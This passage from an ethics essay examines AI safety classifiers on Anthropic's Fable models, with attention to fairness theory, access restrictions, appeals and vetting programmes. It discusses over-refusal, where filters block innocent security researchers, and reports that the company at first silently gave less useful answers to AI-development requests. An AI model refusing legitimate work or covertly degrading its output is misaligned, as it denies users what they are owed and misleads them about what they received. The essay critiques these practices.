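Anthropic answers that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. This is a good reason to choose the Linux Foundation before a single hospital, but a weaker one for choosing between two large banks. The company can add that each new partner increases the risk that the model leaks. If each partner had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the total risk would be about 0.5% with 50 partners and 2% with 200. Any limit on the number of partners will exclude some organisations that closely resemble those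 included.

On 12 June, after learning of a reported way round Fable's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off all its customers. This removed foreigners' comparative complaint that Americans still had access, but it made Americans worse off without making foreigners better off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

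### Being denied what one is owed

A refused user might also have a non-comparative complaint, though it is hard to see why anyone would have a general right to use Anthropic's best model. A paying customer has a right to what the company promised. But Anthropic had announced that it would send some requests to a weaker model, so a customer who sees the notice and gets an answer from Opus has received roughly what Anthropic offered.

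Anthropic handled another restriction less well. Fable's safeguards also covered requests for help in developing advanced AI models, and at first Anthropic made its answers to these requests less useful without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but only "tucked away" in a long technical document. A customer who pays for the best answer and unknowingly gets a worse one has a good complaint, even if all customers get the same treatment.

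Some people may have a claim to help even though Anthropic promised them nothing. If the company could easily stop an attack on a hospital, the hospital's claim resembles that of a stranded islander on a rescuer's route. A programmer who wants slightly better code has no comparable claim.

### Whether the filter judges anyone

A third complaint would be that the company wrongly judged someone dangerous, which is the kind of derogatory judgement that Feinberg counted as an injustice in itself. This complaint is also non-comparative, but it isn't clear that using a statistical filter involves judging the person. An airport guard who searches every bag accuses nobody of carrying a bomb. Similarly, a company that blocks a request at a 1 in 560 chance of malice can hardly believe that the user is malicious. Anthropic's classifiers examine requests and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched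 models in your conversation with Fable 5*, also files and search results, so a web page that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

The wording of a notice can still turn a precaution into an accusation. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by a security practitioner, shows the problem in its title, since "violative" suggests that the user has broken a rule. Closing someone's account or reporting them to the police because of repeated blocks would also be more serious, because the company would then be drawing a conclusion about the person.

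Often the better complaint is that nobody judged the user. Anthropic acknowledges that whether high-risk hacking is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and with what authorisation. A filter that screens requests usually can't verify either. If a bank hires a woman to test its defences and the filter refuses her, nobody has considered the bank's authorisation, the one fact that makes her work legitimate. She is a little like a student whose examiner fails an essay without reading it. But an examiner owes every student a fair reading, whereas a company may owe its users much less, particularly when they can use a slightly weaker model instead. A health department that confines someone who may be harmless needs a far more careful procedure.

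### What fairness metrics miss

Computer scientists have developed many metrics for whether an algorithm treats people fairly. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) apply Feinberg's distinction to these metrics and argue that virtually all of them are comparative. One such metric is whether a program grants loans to men and women at the same rate. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case. Comparative metrics detect nothing wrong because the judge treats everyone equally, although many of the prisoners have not received what they are due.

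The hypothetical filter has the same problem. It refuses 80% of innocent researchers and 0.3% of other innocent users. The company could equalise the two rates by refusing 80% of all users, which would turn away about eight million innocent people. This would count as a great improvement on a metric that compared only the rates of wrongful refusal.

Fazelpour and Lipton also object that fairness metrics usually compare groups that the law protects, such as races and sexes, although people can suffer unjustified disadvantages for other reasons, such as their height. Security researchers are not a protected group, so these metrics could miss the burden on them.

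The judge's error rate would reveal the problem even if the fairness metrics didn't. Accuracy is a poor guide to the filter, though, because it counts a wasted afternoon and a successful attack as equal errors. The filter handles 99.5% of users correctly, but with no filter the company would be right 99.999% of the time, making only 100 mistakes among 10 million users.

### An auditor as the standard

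Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, try to fill the gap with a formal definition. Let *x* stand for the facts about a person, *f*(*x*) for the outcome that an expert auditor thinks the person should get, and *g*(*x*) for the outcome that the algorithm gives. The algorithm is ε-noncomparatively fair with respect to this auditor if

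*d*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) < ε for every *x*,

where *d* measures how far apart two outcomes are. The definition compares each person's outcome with a standard and never with another person's outcome.

They also prove a connection with comparative fairness. If the auditor's scores for any two similar people differ by less than δ, the algorithm's scores for them differ by less than 2ε + δ. Suppose an auditor scores similar loan applicants within one point of each other, and a bank's program stays within two points of the auditor. The program's scores for similar applicants then differ by less than 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 points. This result makes Levine and Pannier's claim that non-comparative justice entails comparative justice more precise. It also limits Hurka's problem of two judges who both give deserved sentences of different lengths, because the sentences can differ by no more than about twice each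 judge's leeway.

The definition is much less useful for yes-or-no decisions. The distance between two answers is then either 0 or 1, so Telukunta and Nadendla recognise that the algorithm has to agree with the auditor in every case. A filter that wrongly refuses one person fails, just like one that wrongly refuses 50,000. That may be right if every refused person has a claim, but the definition doesn't help a company choose between the two filters.

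A deeper problem is that the definition depends on the auditor being fair. Telukunta and Nadendla (2020) concede in an earlier version of the work, *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems*, that a discriminatory auditor would undermine the definition. They propose testing auditors for bias, but their tests are comparative. The judge who denies everyone parole would pass a test of whether similar people get similar treatment, and a program that copied him would count as non-comparatively fair. The definition therefore misses the injustice that Fazelpour and Lipton described.

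One of the auditors that Telukunta and Nadendla invented for their experiments illustrates the danger. It uses defendants' prior offences and current charge to predict whether they will reoffend. As printed, the rule classes someone with more than three prior offences as likely to reoffend if the current charge is a misdemeanour, but not if it is a felony. This makes little sense, yet the auditor passed the researchers' test of equal outcomes, with differences of only five percentage points between the sexes and two between racial groups.

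The definition also assumes that the auditor and the algorithm have the same facts. An auditor who saw only the bank tester's request might well block it, and the filter would then count as fair to the tester. An auditor who had also seen the tester's contract would let the request through. Anyone using the definition first has to decide which facts determine what a person is due, and that is the main question in the tester's case.

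### Explanation, appeal and vetting

Explaining to customers that a weaker model answered resolves the complaint about being misled and lets them check the work or go elsewhere. An honest notice could also remove most of the insult by stating that nearly everyone who receives it has done nothing wrong. Detailed reasons might help attackers, so a company should limit how much it reveals. Anthropic had a similar grievance in June, when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

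An appeal would let someone consider facts that the filter missed. Anthropic's help page invites users to report mistaken blocks, and the company uses the reports to improve its classifiers, which helps future users more than the person who complains. A successful appeal could also bring a refund. The company charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, even when it blocks them before the model produces any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, but innocent biologists are charged too.

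Vetted access comes closest to answering the bank tester's complaint. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security professionals can apply for looser safeguards by proving who they are and what they do. The company aims to reply within seven business days. Helton compares this vetting to the checks banks make on their customers.

The programme also creates comparative complaints. Individuals can get only one of its three levels of access. Anthropic also considers the applicant's legal environment and whether someone could compel them to share access, so an honest researcher may be refused access because of what her government might do. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others.

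Vetting also produces mistakes. Suppose that all 50,090 people refused in the invented example apply, and that reviewers approve 95% of the innocent applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. At half an hour per application, the reviews would take a dozen people about a year. About 47,500 innocent people would get access, along with four or five malicious ones. The other 2,500 innocent people would make up 97% of those rejected. Unlike the people the filter stopped, each of them could say that somebody had looked at their case and wrongly decided not to trust them.
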